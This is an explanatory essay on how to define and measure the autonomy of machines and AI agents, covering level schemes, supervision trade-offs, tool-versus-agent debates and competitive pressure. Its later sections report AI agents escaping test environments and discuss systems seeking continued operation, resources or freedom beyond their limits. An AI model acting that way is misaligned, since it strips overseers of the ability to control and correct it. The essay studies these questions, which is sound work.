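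The AI agent is a case of over-trust. It is highly autonomous by the Defense Science Board's first sentence, but barely autonomous by Antsaklis's definition, because it needs constant help. Both descriptions are correct, but they refer to different properties. The company's security staff should go by granted freedom, since the agent's permissions determine how much damage a bad repair can do, and the staff can reduce them today. The agent's lack of goals of its own should not reassure them much, because it could delete the customer records while trying to follow its instructions. A manager who hopes to run the servers with fewer engineers should look at self-sufficiency instead, and would find that this agent saves very little work, because somebody has to check every repair.

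## The dimensions along which autonomy grows

A company can increase the freedom it grants its AI agent in several ways. It can assign the agent billing as well as server repairs, stop approving each repair, leave the agent running over a weekend, or share the password to the backups. The company can make any one of these changes without the others, so describing the agent only as "more autonomous" doesn't specify which change it made.

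A dimension of autonomy is one respect in which a system can have more or less freedom to act. Engineers and policy analysts have proposed many dimensions since the 1970s and have combined several of them into numbered levels, like those for self-driving cars. These levels are easy to remember, but a change in level may not show which dimensions have changed.

### Scharre's three dimensions

In 2015, Scharre blamed much of the confusion about autonomy on people using one word for three things: the task a machine performs, its relationship to the people who control it, and its complexity.

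The task matters because a machine is autonomous only at particular tasks. Some military aircraft, for example, have a system that takes over the controls if a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. The pilot flies the rest of the time, so the aircraft is autonomous at avoiding the ground and at little else.

Human control over a machine has three standard levels. A person is *in the loop* if the machine must wait for their approval before it acts, *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene. For example, an engineer who approves each of an AI agent's commands is in the loop. An engineer who watches the agent run commands and can stop it is on the loop, but only while actually watching, even if company policy requires constant supervision.

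The scale from "automatic" to "autonomous" measures complexity. Complexity describes the machine rather than what people let it do, so it may not belong on the list of dimensions.

Scharre argues that the three dimensions are independent. A thermostat works without supervision, but it is simple and has only one task. Better reasoning doesn't give a machine more tasks, so a car that learns to park more smoothly still has only the task of parking.

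Scharre therefore calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term, because it suggests a single scale with a top. No machine performs every military task, and even a drone that has lost radio contact can do only what its commanders allowed when they launched it. Scharre would rather ask how much autonomy a job requires. In 2015, aircraft without radio contact could already carry out surveillance, jam signals or strike preprogrammed fixed targets, but a person still had to approve strikes on targets found during the flight. Undersea vehicles could complete whole missions without direct supervision because they had few obstacles to avoid. Land vehicles could follow a convoy but weren't ready to navigate cluttered terrain without radio contact.

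"Fully autonomous" can still clearly describe one named task, if it means that nobody can intervene in it, but the term becomes confusing when people apply it to a whole machine.

### Time, distance, tools and stakes

Someone deciding how much freedom to grant a machine also has to consider how long it will work between contacts with people. An agent that works for ten hours before anybody looks at the results can do more damage than one that works for ten minutes. Distance also delays human intervention. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so engineers on Earth who saw a rover rolling toward a cliff would be too late to stop it. Even though they have authority over the rover, they have to let it brake by itself.

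An AI system's autonomy also depends on its tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that the same model can have very different effects depending on its tools and surroundings. An AI financial adviser that only recommends trades can't lose money unless the client takes the advice. If the client connects it to a trading account, it can make trades worth millions of dollars by itself.

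Stakes include both how much harm an action can do and whether anyone can reverse it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent delete files, but deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days. If the company removes the bin, the agent has more freedom, even though its list of commands is the same.

Difficult surroundings make a task harder without giving the machine more freedom. A delivery robot in a crowded street may have the same permissions as one in an empty corridor, though its owner should consider the crowd before reducing supervision. Permitting a robot to leave the corridor, however, increases its freedom.

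### Ten levels and four stages

One of the most influential scales of automation comes from undersea engineering. By the late 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, often at great risk, and nobody could build a robot to do their work alone. Engineers wanted computers to share control of underwater vehicles and mechanical arms with operators at the surface. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways to divide the work:

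1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
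7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

A mechanical arm at MIT, where Sheridan worked, is one example of the lowest level. An operator could teach the arm to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, then start the routine with one button. The arm kept turning and pulling until the nut came free, and the operator could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick. Although the arm moved by itself, it belongs near the bottom of the scale because the operator had worked out the routine in advance.

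The scale combines several dimensions. Levels 2 to 4 differ mostly in who thinks of the options. At level 5, the computer needs the person's approval to act, while at level 6 it can act without approval but the person can stop it. From level 7 to level 9, the computer is equally free to act, and only the person's knowledge of its actions changes. For example, a program that reports every bank transfer it makes is at level 7, and one that reports transfers only on request is at level 8, but both can make the same transfers.

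*Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank only meant their levels of automation to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the levels didn't guide designers, but Sheridan and Verplank had never meant them to. Sheridan was surprised by how seriously people took the levels.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, which a single level for the whole task would not show. A smoke alarm automates the first two stages, detecting smoke and treating it as a sign of fire, but leaves the people in the building to choose what to do and do it. A sprinkler system that turns itself on automates all four. Watson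 for Oncology, which could only advise doctors, automated much of the analysis, less of the choice and none of the treatment.

### The driving levels

The most familiar levels of autonomy are those for cars. SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarize roughly as follows.

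| Level | What the vehicle does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automated driving | All the driving |
| 1 | Assists with one automated system | Drives |
| 2 | Combines several automated functions | Stays engaged |
| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | Stays ready to take over |
| 4 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives by itself in all conditions | Nothing |

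The dimension that changes depends on the step. From level 1 to level 2, the vehicle takes on more functions; from level 3 to level 4, the driver no longer has to be ready to take over; and from level 4 to level 5, the vehicle can drive anywhere. A level 4 shuttle that drives slowly around one university campus without a driver therefore ranks above a level 3 car that covers hundreds of miles of highway. The ranking is correct about who has to be ready to drive, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the shuttle can do more.

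The standard doesn't call any of these vehicles "autonomous". CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that the word means different things in everyday language, state laws and the industry, so using it would add little precision. The standard also avoids "autonomous vehicle" because its drafters prefer to name the task that a system automates. A car with an automated highway feature is an ordinary car whenever the feature is off. The drafters avoid "self-driving" too, since people apply it to systems with different capabilities. According to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), an SAE magazine, the standard has discouraged the word "autonomous" since its first edition in 2014.

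### Mission, environment and independence

NIST's scheme for unmanned vehicles, ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), came out of workshops that began in 2003, with people from more than 20 government organizations. Its 2007 version has three axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and the machine's independence from people.

NIST uses a washing machine to explain why three axes are needed. The machine runs a wash without human help, but few engineers would call it highly autonomous, because its task is simple and its surroundings hardly change. NIST suggests measuring independence by the share of a mission during which operators intervene and the share of the plan that people prepare beforehand. It also considers the kind of orders people give, because an operator who controls a robot's individual motors leaves it much less to do than one who assigns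 it a whole mission.

Difficulty is harder to measure. NIST proposes dividing the number of moves available to a robot by the number that would serve its mission. On a flat, open field, every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If a robot can turn in eight directions but only two are passable, the ratio is 4. If none is passable, the difficulty is infinite. But a robot crossing a bridge may also have a ratio of 1, even though a bridge just 5 percent wider than the robot is much harder to cross than a field. NIST therefore adds a separate rating for how difficult the acceptable moves are.

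Averaging the three axes gives a single number, but NIST considers it "probably an over-simplified index". Averages can mislead even within one axis. Suppose a robot scores 8 out of 10 for tactics but 2 for perception. Its average is 5, but it can't carry out a complex mission if it can't see what is happening. NIST would therefore sometimes use the lowest score instead. The axes also overlap, especially mission and environment, so an average may count the same difficulty twice.

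Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, accept a single number and give a formula for it:

α = I × (1 − e^(−C/λ))

Here α is autonomy, and I is independence from people and other systems, on a scale from 0 to 1. C is the complexity of the task, λ is a benchmark for what counts as complex at the time, and e is about 2.718.

A washing machine that needs no help has I = 1. If its task is only a tenth as complex as the benchmark, its autonomy is about 0.10. A car that is half independent, with a task twice as complex as the benchmark, scores 0.5 × (1 − e^(−2)), or about 0.43. If engineers grow used to harder tasks and the benchmark doubles, the car's score falls to about 0.32, although the car and its permissions haven't changed. Beernaert and colleagues accept this consequence and expect today's autonomous machines to seem merely automated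 in the future. But it is a serious drawback for an official who wants to know what a machine may do.

No machine can score 1 on this formula, because that would require an infinitely complex task. Beernaert and colleagues therefore consider full autonomy unattainable. Their objection differs from Scharre's. To combine a machine's scores on several tasks, they also have to weight each task.

The schemes from NIST and from Beernaert and colleagues both include the difficulty of the machine's task. They are useful to engineers who want to know what a machine can handle without help, but less useful for tracking how much freedom people grant it, since people can change that freedom without changing the task or the machine.

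### Scales for AI agents

AI agents vary in more ways than cars because the same model can work as a tutor, a bookkeeper or a programmer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an agent by four properties:

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect the environment.
- **Goal complexity** concerns how complicated the goals are that the agent can pursue.
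- **Generality** concerns how wide a range of work the agent can do.

The six levels of autonomy are adapted from the levels of driving automation. At the lowest level, the agent can do only what its principal, the person it acts for, dictates. At the next level, it performs one automated task while the principal directly oversees everything else. At the highest, it performs all tasks without oversight. Because the scale combines tasks and oversight, some systems are hard to place on it. A land mine, for example, has only one task, which suggests a low level, but nobody oversees it, which suggests the highest.

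The efficacy scale combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. An agent that only observes scores 0 in every environment. An agent with limited powers in the physical world scores 3, the same as an agent with moderate powers that can affect the world only through people. An agent in a simulation scores lower for the same powers, since its operators can usually reset the simulation. An AI agent on a live server doesn't fit well into any of these environments, because it can delete customer records without going through a person but doesn't handle physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scale as a rough guide and suggest that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility could improve it.

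At the lowest level of goal complexity, the agent has a single goal that it can pursue directly. At higher levels, it has to break a goal into many smaller ones and balance them. At the highest level, it also has to generate its own goals, which is autonomy in setting goals rather than freedom that someone has granted it.

Because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the properties separate, they can oppose full autonomy except when an agent's effects are wholly contained, it is reliably aligned with what people want, and its capabilities are limited. A game-playing program on an isolated computer might meet these conditions, while a program that controls a power station would not.

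*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its five levels on the user's role. It illustrates each level with the same agent, given the same tools and the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

1. As an *operator*, the user plans and directs the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes articles when asked.
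2. As a *collaborator*, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences, but the agent does the planning and the work.
4. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for an important action.
5. As an *observer*, the user can read a log of the agent's actions and press an emergency stop, but can't otherwise influence the work.

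Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They separate this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that does calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy but little agency if its only tool is a calculator. An agent that can browse the web and run code but asks its user for guidance throughout has more agency and less autonomy.

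Both properties are part of the freedom an agent is granted, but separate words for them are useful. A company worried about the second agent could remove its web browser or have its user check it more often, and each measure would prevent different accidents.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a developer who gave the agent access to a database would have to renew it. They also suggest testing an agent's level by first running it without help. If it completes enough of the tasks, it is at the observer level. Otherwise, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds.

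This test measures an agent's self-sufficiency, or how little help it needs, which isn't quite the freedom that the definition describes. Suppose a company lets a clumsy agent do whatever it likes. The agent fails when it works alone but succeeds with advice, so the test puts it at the consultant level, even though its actual users are only observers. A certifier would also have to examine the agent's permissions and how its owner uses it.

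Two agents can pose similar risks even if they are correctly assigned different levels of autonomy. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn money alone and another that needs a user's approval to do so. If the user approves everything with a click, the second agent is about as risky as the first.

### The dispute over levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (Defense Science Board, 2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies and recommended that the Pentagon abandon the whole approach. It criticized people for treating Sheridan's vocabulary, which describes how a person and a computer are working together at a given moment, as a plan for building ever more independent machines.

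A military vehicle may operate at several levels of autonomy at once. A drone can follow its route by itself while one person aims the camera and another decides whether to fire. These levels may also change between takeoff, flight and landing, so a single level assigned to the whole mission would be wrong for at least part of it.

The Defense Science Board also blamed levels of autonomy for bad designs. Developers who aimed for the next level concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected how it would work with its operators. The resulting machines coped badly with unexpected conditions, and the military needed extra staff to make up for what they lacked. Talk of levels encouraged commanders to fear that machines would be beyond anyone's control.

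The board instead wanted designers to divide functions between the computer and a person for each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and for each phase of the mission. Designers would also state what they were giving up. For example, a plan that works best in expected conditions may be hard to revise when something goes wrong.

This is good advice for designing a drone, but it would be hard to turn into a traffic law. A legislature could require a licensed driver at level 3 but not at level 4, and the public could understand the rule. A chart of functions, ranks and phases would be much harder to explain to car buyers. Beernaert and colleagues criticize levels as largely subjective but agree that they are easy to understand. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that without gradations, regulators may apply the same standards to very different agents, burdening harmless ones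 or leaving dangerous ones with too little oversight.

A shared set of levels also gives people something definite to argue about. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), one of the people behind the driving standard conceded that it was only a convention and could have been different, but said that critics needed its language to make their arguments. The interviewee rejected labels such as "Level 2-Plus", insisting that there were no levels in between. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) credits the standard with giving engineers a common terminology, and adds that it later came to recognize the roles people play in automated driving.

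Levels work fairly well for cars because most other things stay the same. Every car on the scale drives on roads, can kill people and uses much the same controls. The Pentagon's machines differed far more in their tasks and surroundings, and AI agents also differ in their tools. A single level describes a system less fully when more dimensions vary.

### Comparing machines

The table below compares the land mine, chess program, self-driving car and software-writing AI agent discussed earlier, to show when a single ranking is justified. The agent appears twice, once running in isolation with an engineer approving every command, and once running overnight on live servers with an engineer on call to stop it.

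Each machine gets a score from 1 to 3 on five dimensions. The scores are rough judgments, and a higher score means more freedom:

- **Tasks:** one narrow task, a job made up of many tasks, or several unrelated jobs.
- **Supervision:** a person in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop.
- **Time without contact:** minutes, hours, or weeks and longer.
- **Tools:** fixed equipment, general-purpose tools in an isolated space, or general-purpose tools with access to live systems.
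- **Stakes:** mistakes that people can easily undo, serious losses that may be permanent, or deaths.

| Machine | Tasks | Supervision | Time | Tools | Stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Chess program | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-driving car | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| AI agent, isolated | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| AI agent, overnight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

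As with intelligence, we can rank two machines without weighting the dimensions if one is at least as free as the other on every dimension and freer on at least one. By this test, the overnight agent is more autonomous than the isolated agent, since it has the same job but more freedom in every other respect.

The car, the mine and the overnight agent are also clearly more autonomous than the chess program. The mine ranks above the chess program despite being much simpler because the comparison concerns freedom rather than intelligence. The ranking also depends on the list of dimensions, and adding dimensions can only reduce the number of clear rankings. If we added the number of options at each decision, for example, the mine would no longer be clearly more autonomous, because the chess program often has dozens of legal moves while the mine can only explode or not.

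In the other six of the ten possible comparisons, neither system is clearly more autonomous. The mine is freer than the overnight agent in supervision, time and stakes, but the agent has more tasks and tools. Their totals are equal, but this doesn't establish that they are equally autonomous, because giving every dimension the same weight when adding up the columns is also a choice.

An arms inspector might give double weight to supervision and stakes, which would put the mine ahead of the agent, 17 to 15. A company's security officer might instead give double weight to tasks and tools, which would put the agent ahead, 16 to 13. Each could defend those weights for their own work, but neither set is right for every purpose.

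The size of the scores is also arbitrary. A score of 3 for deaths means only that deaths are worse than permanent losses, not that the difference is as large as the one between minutes and hours. If deaths scored 10 instead, the order within the stakes column would be the same, but the mine's total would rise to 18 and the car's to 17. The car would then be far ahead of the overnight agent, which would stay at 11, instead of just behind it.

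Anyone who publishes a single autonomy score for such different machines should therefore explain the weights and the scale. An official who can't justify them can set a separate limit on each dimension instead, for example by requiring an AI agent to have a backup before it deletes anything and to check in with a person every eight hours.

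## How intelligence and autonomy are related

Intelligence and autonomy can change separately. A company that makes its AI agent check in with a person every eight hours reduces the agent's autonomy, but the agent is no worse at choosing repairs. The company could also make the agent more intelligent by switching to a better model, without changing its permissions. In practice, intelligence and autonomy tend to rise together, and people disagree about whether anyone can prevent this.

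### The separation argument

In a 2018 interview with The Verge, *The future of war will be fought by machines*, Scharre argued for separating intelligence from autonomy. Scharre described autonomy as "simply the freedom, whether of a human or machine, to perform some action", and compared machines to children, who get to stay out later, drive a car and go off to college as they grow up. People can likewise give machines more autonomy as the machines become more intelligent, Scharre said, "but we don't have to".

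The argument has four steps:

1. A system that chooses better can handle harder tasks.
2. This gives people a reason to grant it more freedom.
3. People can have a reason to grant freedom and still refuse.
4. So greater intelligence makes greater autonomy more reasonable but doesn't bring it about.

Driving licenses illustrate the third step. A 13-year-old who has driven tractors for years may handle a car better than many adults but can't get a license, while a careless 50-year-old driver already has one. Lawmakers had skill in mind when they set the minimum age, but drivers get the freedom to use the road from the license, not from their skill. Children gain most of their freedom at 18 whatever their parents think, but nobody has to give a machine more freedom when it reaches a certain age.

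Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, rely on the same distinction. They write that an AI system's effects depend on what it can do, what it has permission to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it, so they reject the simple rule that a more capable system is more dangerous.

### When freedom is worth granting

A small calculation shows how strong the reasons in the second step are. Suppose an AI agent handles a series of server faults. For each one, it can restart the server from a backup, which is always worth 5, or attempt a bold repair, which is worth 10 in half of cases and −20 in the rest. The agent judges whether the repair will work, and its judgment is right with probability q. It attempts the repair whenever it thinks the repair will work.

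In the good cases, the agent gets 10 if it judges correctly and 5 if it doesn't. In the bad cases, it gets 5 if it judges correctly and −20 if it doesn't. Its average is

½ × [10q + 5(1 − q)] + ½ × [5q − 20(1 − q)] = 15q − 7.5

The agent's owner could forbid bold repairs and collect 5 every time. Letting the agent choose freely is better only if 15q − 7.5 is more than 5, which requires q to be above 5/6, or about 0.83. An agent that judges correctly 80 percent of the time averages 4.5, so its owner would do better to forbid the repairs.

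Now suppose a supervisor watches the agent, catches 80 percent of the bad repairs and replaces them with restarts, at no cost. The average result of a mistaken repair rises from −20 to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−20) = 0, and the agent's overall average becomes 2.5 + 5q. Any agent with q above 1/2 is then worth using, because its average is above 5.

| Accuracy (q) | Bold repairs forbidden | Free choice | Supervised choice |
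|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Each row describes one agent with a fixed level of skill. The owner of an agent with an accuracy of 0.7 can get an average of 3, 5 or 6 from it, depending only on how much freedom it has.

The supervisor adds 10(1 − q) per decision, so supervision is worth less as the agent improves. If supervision costs 0.5 per decision, the owner should forbid bold repairs when q is below 0.6, allow them under supervision between 0.6 and 0.95, and let the agent choose freely above 0.95. In this sense, better choosers deserve more freedom. But the thresholds also depend on the stakes. If a bad repair costs 200 instead of 20, unsupervised free choice beats forbidding repairs only when q is above about 0.976. Without supervision, an agent with an accuracy of 0.9 should therefore be free to choose in the original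 job but not in this one.

These figures show how much autonomy it would be wise to grant, but owners don't always follow them. An owner may leave an agent with an accuracy of 0.7 alone all night because supervisors are expensive, or confine an agent that is almost never wrong because the law requires it.

### Four combinations

If neither property brings the other with it, all four combinations of high and low should exist, and they do.

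| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low intelligence** | A small language model that suggests the next word of a text message | A land mine, or a bot that bids in online auctions |
| **High intelligence** | An advanced model that only answers questions | The same model working overnight with the passwords to live servers |

The bidding bot and the small language model come from *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. A bidding bot may need only a few rules about when to raise a bid, but it spends its owner's money without asking. The small language model can write about almost anything, though not very well, and the person typing decides whether to use its suggestions.

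Aguirre uses AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as an example of a capable system under close control. Because AlphaGo plays only Go, an advanced general model is a better example of high intelligence under the CNAS definition. The same model also appears in both high-intelligence boxes, so the difference between them can't be due to how well it reasons.

Expensive machines don't always have more autonomy than cheap ones. In Metis' *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021), an interview for a German military university, Scharre said that a drone anyone could buy from the Chinese company DJI had more autonomy than the US Air Force's Reaper. Larger drones cost more, while autonomy is one of the easier features to obtain.

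The table shows that each combination is possible, but not that all are equally common. For example, most people would hesitate to give the server passwords to the small language model.

### Scharre's third dimension

Scharre's own list of the dimensions of autonomy seems to contradict the claim that autonomy and intelligence differ. The list includes the machine's complexity, along with its task and its relationship to the people who control it. If a machine that makes more sophisticated decisions is more autonomous by definition, then it becomes more autonomous as it becomes more intelligent, even if nobody gives it more freedom to act.

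The contradiction disappears if autonomy means the freedom a machine is given, because complexity describes how the machine reaches its decisions, so it belongs with intelligence. This also explains how a thermostat can be at the bottom of the scale from "automatic" to "autonomous" and still count as an autonomous system in *Army of None*, as C4ISRNet's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war* reports.

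In the 2021 interview, Scharre told Metis that trying to define autonomous weapons by the machine's intelligence is "largely a fruitless exercise". He preferred to ask which functions a machine performs on its own.

A critic may object that defining autonomy as granted freedom is merely convenient. Engineers usually mean self-sufficiency, and how much help a machine needs does depend on how well it chooses. It depends less on this where something else, such as the fence beside the airport train's track, reduces what the machine has to handle.

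Self-sufficiency also helps explain why intelligence and autonomy tend to rise together. Helping a machine takes time and money, so people give more freedom to machines that need less help. The first two steps of the separation argument allow for this. The argument would fail only if needing no help were the same as having permission, but the early Mars rovers were able to do more than they were permitted to do.

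### Tools and agents

A more serious objection is that a machine may need freedom in order to become intelligent. This was at issue in a long dispute about "tool AI". In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned about superintelligent machines, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. (An agent here is a system that carries out its own choices, a narrower meaning than usual.)

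*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. Karnofsky pointed out that a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would do best by some measure, given the available data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky expected that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in almost any software. He concluded that a very intelligent machine could be a tool, and that it would have no reason to trick its users because it would not be instructed to bring about any result.

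This is close to the separation argument written as a program. Calculating the best action takes intelligence, and carrying it out takes autonomy.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools would lose to agents in the market and would also be less intelligent, because a system that can act has better ways to learn. Suppose a system has to find a new material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within a degree. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand tests. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range every time, so ten tests are enough. Gwern cites theoretical results with similar reductions in the number of tests needed.

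Some skills are almost impossible to learn without acting. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip an object, so a record of random movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that acts on its best guess and adjusts to the result can improve steadily. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in the human games.

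Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only give advice, as a tool does, so it does as well as a tool when acting is no use and better when acting helps.

The proof assumes that the agent knows when to hold back, and Gwern concedes that it needs enough data to learn this. In the server example, an agent with an accuracy of 0.7 trusts its own judgment too much, so it averages 3 when it chooses freely, even though it could get 5 by always restarting. If it knew how often it was wrong, it would calculate that a repair it expected to succeed was worth only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and it would restart the server instead.

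Gwern's examples of learning are convincing, but most of them need very little freedom in the outside world. AlphaGo needed only the freedom to play Go against itself. Many of the other "actions" in the essay are choices about which examples to study or how long to work on a problem. Developers can let a system try any action in a simulation and later use the system only as an adviser. Karnofsky similarly suggested that a tool could treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, explain what to collect and why. Once particular kinds of request had proved reliable, people could stop reviewing them, so the tool's autonomy would increase one step at a time and by somebody's decision.

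The objection is partly right where a system can learn only by acting with something at stake. A negotiating system, for example, learns what the other side will accept by making offers. If a person has to approve every offer, the system learns more slowly and may never become as good. Withholding freedom can therefore limit a system's intelligence, to a degree that depends on the task.

Advice also affects the world when people follow it. Gwern notes that drivers who follow Google Maps change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. A user who accepts every recommendation without reviewing it still has the right to decide but no longer uses it.

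Neither side predicted the next decade very well. A participant in a later discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, judged both sides "fairly wrong" because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". The second part of that judgment is now out of date because AI agents have since been developed. Karnofsky was right that highly capable models could exist as advisers, but people also wanted them to act, as Gwern predicted.

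### Competitors who delegate

Gwern's economic argument is that people want results rather than advice. For example, a traveler wants to reach the destination more than to have good directions to it. Human supervisors also slow decisions down. If a supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make each decision, even an infinitely fast program would only double the overall speed.

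The server example shows how strong this pressure can be. An agent with an accuracy of 0.9 averages 6 per decision alone and 7 with a supervisor. If the supervisor doubles the time each decision takes, the unsupervised agent makes two decisions in the time the supervised agent makes one, so it earns 12 while the supervised agent earns 7. The company that keeps its supervisor loses business to the one that doesn't, despite making better decisions.

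Supervisors can also become less useful as machines improve. In "advanced chess", people and chess programs play as teams. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

The agent can also do better alone with the servers. At an accuracy of 0.95, a free supervisor adds only 0.5 per decision, and this gain becomes a loss if the supervisor also blocks more than about a fifth of the good repairs.

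In some markets, people already can't supervise each decision. Scharre told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that people can't intervene in stock trades that take milliseconds, and mentioned the "flash crashes" that have resulted.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that competition between companies and between countries favors systems that are more autonomous and therefore more dangerous. They consider global coordination the only way out of this race. Karnofsky had heard a version of this argument by 2012, and replied that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent for an advantage would ignore safety research anyway, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them.

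Competition does not refute the separation argument, because a decision made under pressure is still a decision. Some organizations have resisted that pressure for a long time. Scharre told The Verge in 2018 that engineers at the Pentagon's research agency had made autonomous technology work, but that much of it never reached the field, partly because the fighters didn't want to give up their jobs.

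Rules can also relieve the pressure. After a flash crash in 2010, American regulators introduced pauses in the trading of any stock whose price moves too far too fast. The trading programs were as clever as before but had less freedom, and because the rule applied to all of them, no firm lost out by obeying it.

Competition does make it harder to take back the freedom given to an AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate to AI may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger grows as these stop being realistic. For example, a firm that has dismissed all its traders can still switch off its trading program, but it would have nobody left who knows how to trade.

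### Freedom that nobody granted

The argument that intelligence and autonomy are separate depends on people controlling how much freedom a machine has. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had left the test environments meant to contain them. If a system can use its skill to get past its limits, greater intelligence may bring greater freedom.

One reply is that such freedom isn't autonomy in the sense used here, because nobody granted it. A prisoner who climbs the wall is free but still under sentence. The distinction is useful to anyone investigating a system's escape, who has to find out separately what people permitted, what the system could reach and how well it could plan. It is less useful for preventing an escape, because whether the restrictions hold depends partly on how intelligent the system is.

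According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system poses a danger of escape only if it combines intelligence with goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralyzed, may be very intelligent yet have no affordances. AI systems are seldom so limited, since even one on an isolated computer can influence the people who read its answers. To show how much internet access adds, Bengio and colleagues point to what human hackers have achieved with it and note that the head of an organization could now do the whole job remotely.

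The same permission therefore lets a more intelligent system do more. A weak model with a web browser can look up the weather, while a strong one may find a security flaw in a site it visits. The company that upgraded its agent's model but kept the same permissions may have enabled the agent to do more than the company realized. Officials who set limits on a system need to review them whenever the model improves, even if nobody has asked for more freedom.

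A system also needs a reason to push against its limits. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that extra resources, continued operation or more freedom could be useful for many goals, so a system might seek them without valuing them for themselves, though not every capable system must do so. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* is more pessimistic. It argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one.

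Chess programs are some evidence against a general rule of this kind, since they became far better than any human player without pursuing any goal except winning at chess. But they have no model of the world outside the board, so they are weak evidence about systems that have one.

The argument that intelligence does not bring autonomy therefore holds only while the limits on a system are strong enough to contain it, and keeping them strong enough becomes harder as the system improves.

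### Building intelligence without autonomy

Several researchers want the benefits of intelligent machines without giving any one machine broad freedom to act. They propose withholding different things from the machines.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could consist of many services, each of which performs a limited task and delivers a result. One service might design a bridge, another look for weaknesses in the design, and a third estimate the cost, while people decide whether to build it. Some services could even develop new ones. Together they might do everything people hope for from a superintelligent machine, though none would have long-term plans of its own. Drexler mainly limits the task, so each service can be extremely good at what it does. At the end of the essay on tool AI, Gwern describes Drexler as arguing that narrow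 tools will win out economically despite the advantages of agents. The rise of general AI agents is evidence against that forecast, although it doesn't show that a world of services would be any less safe.

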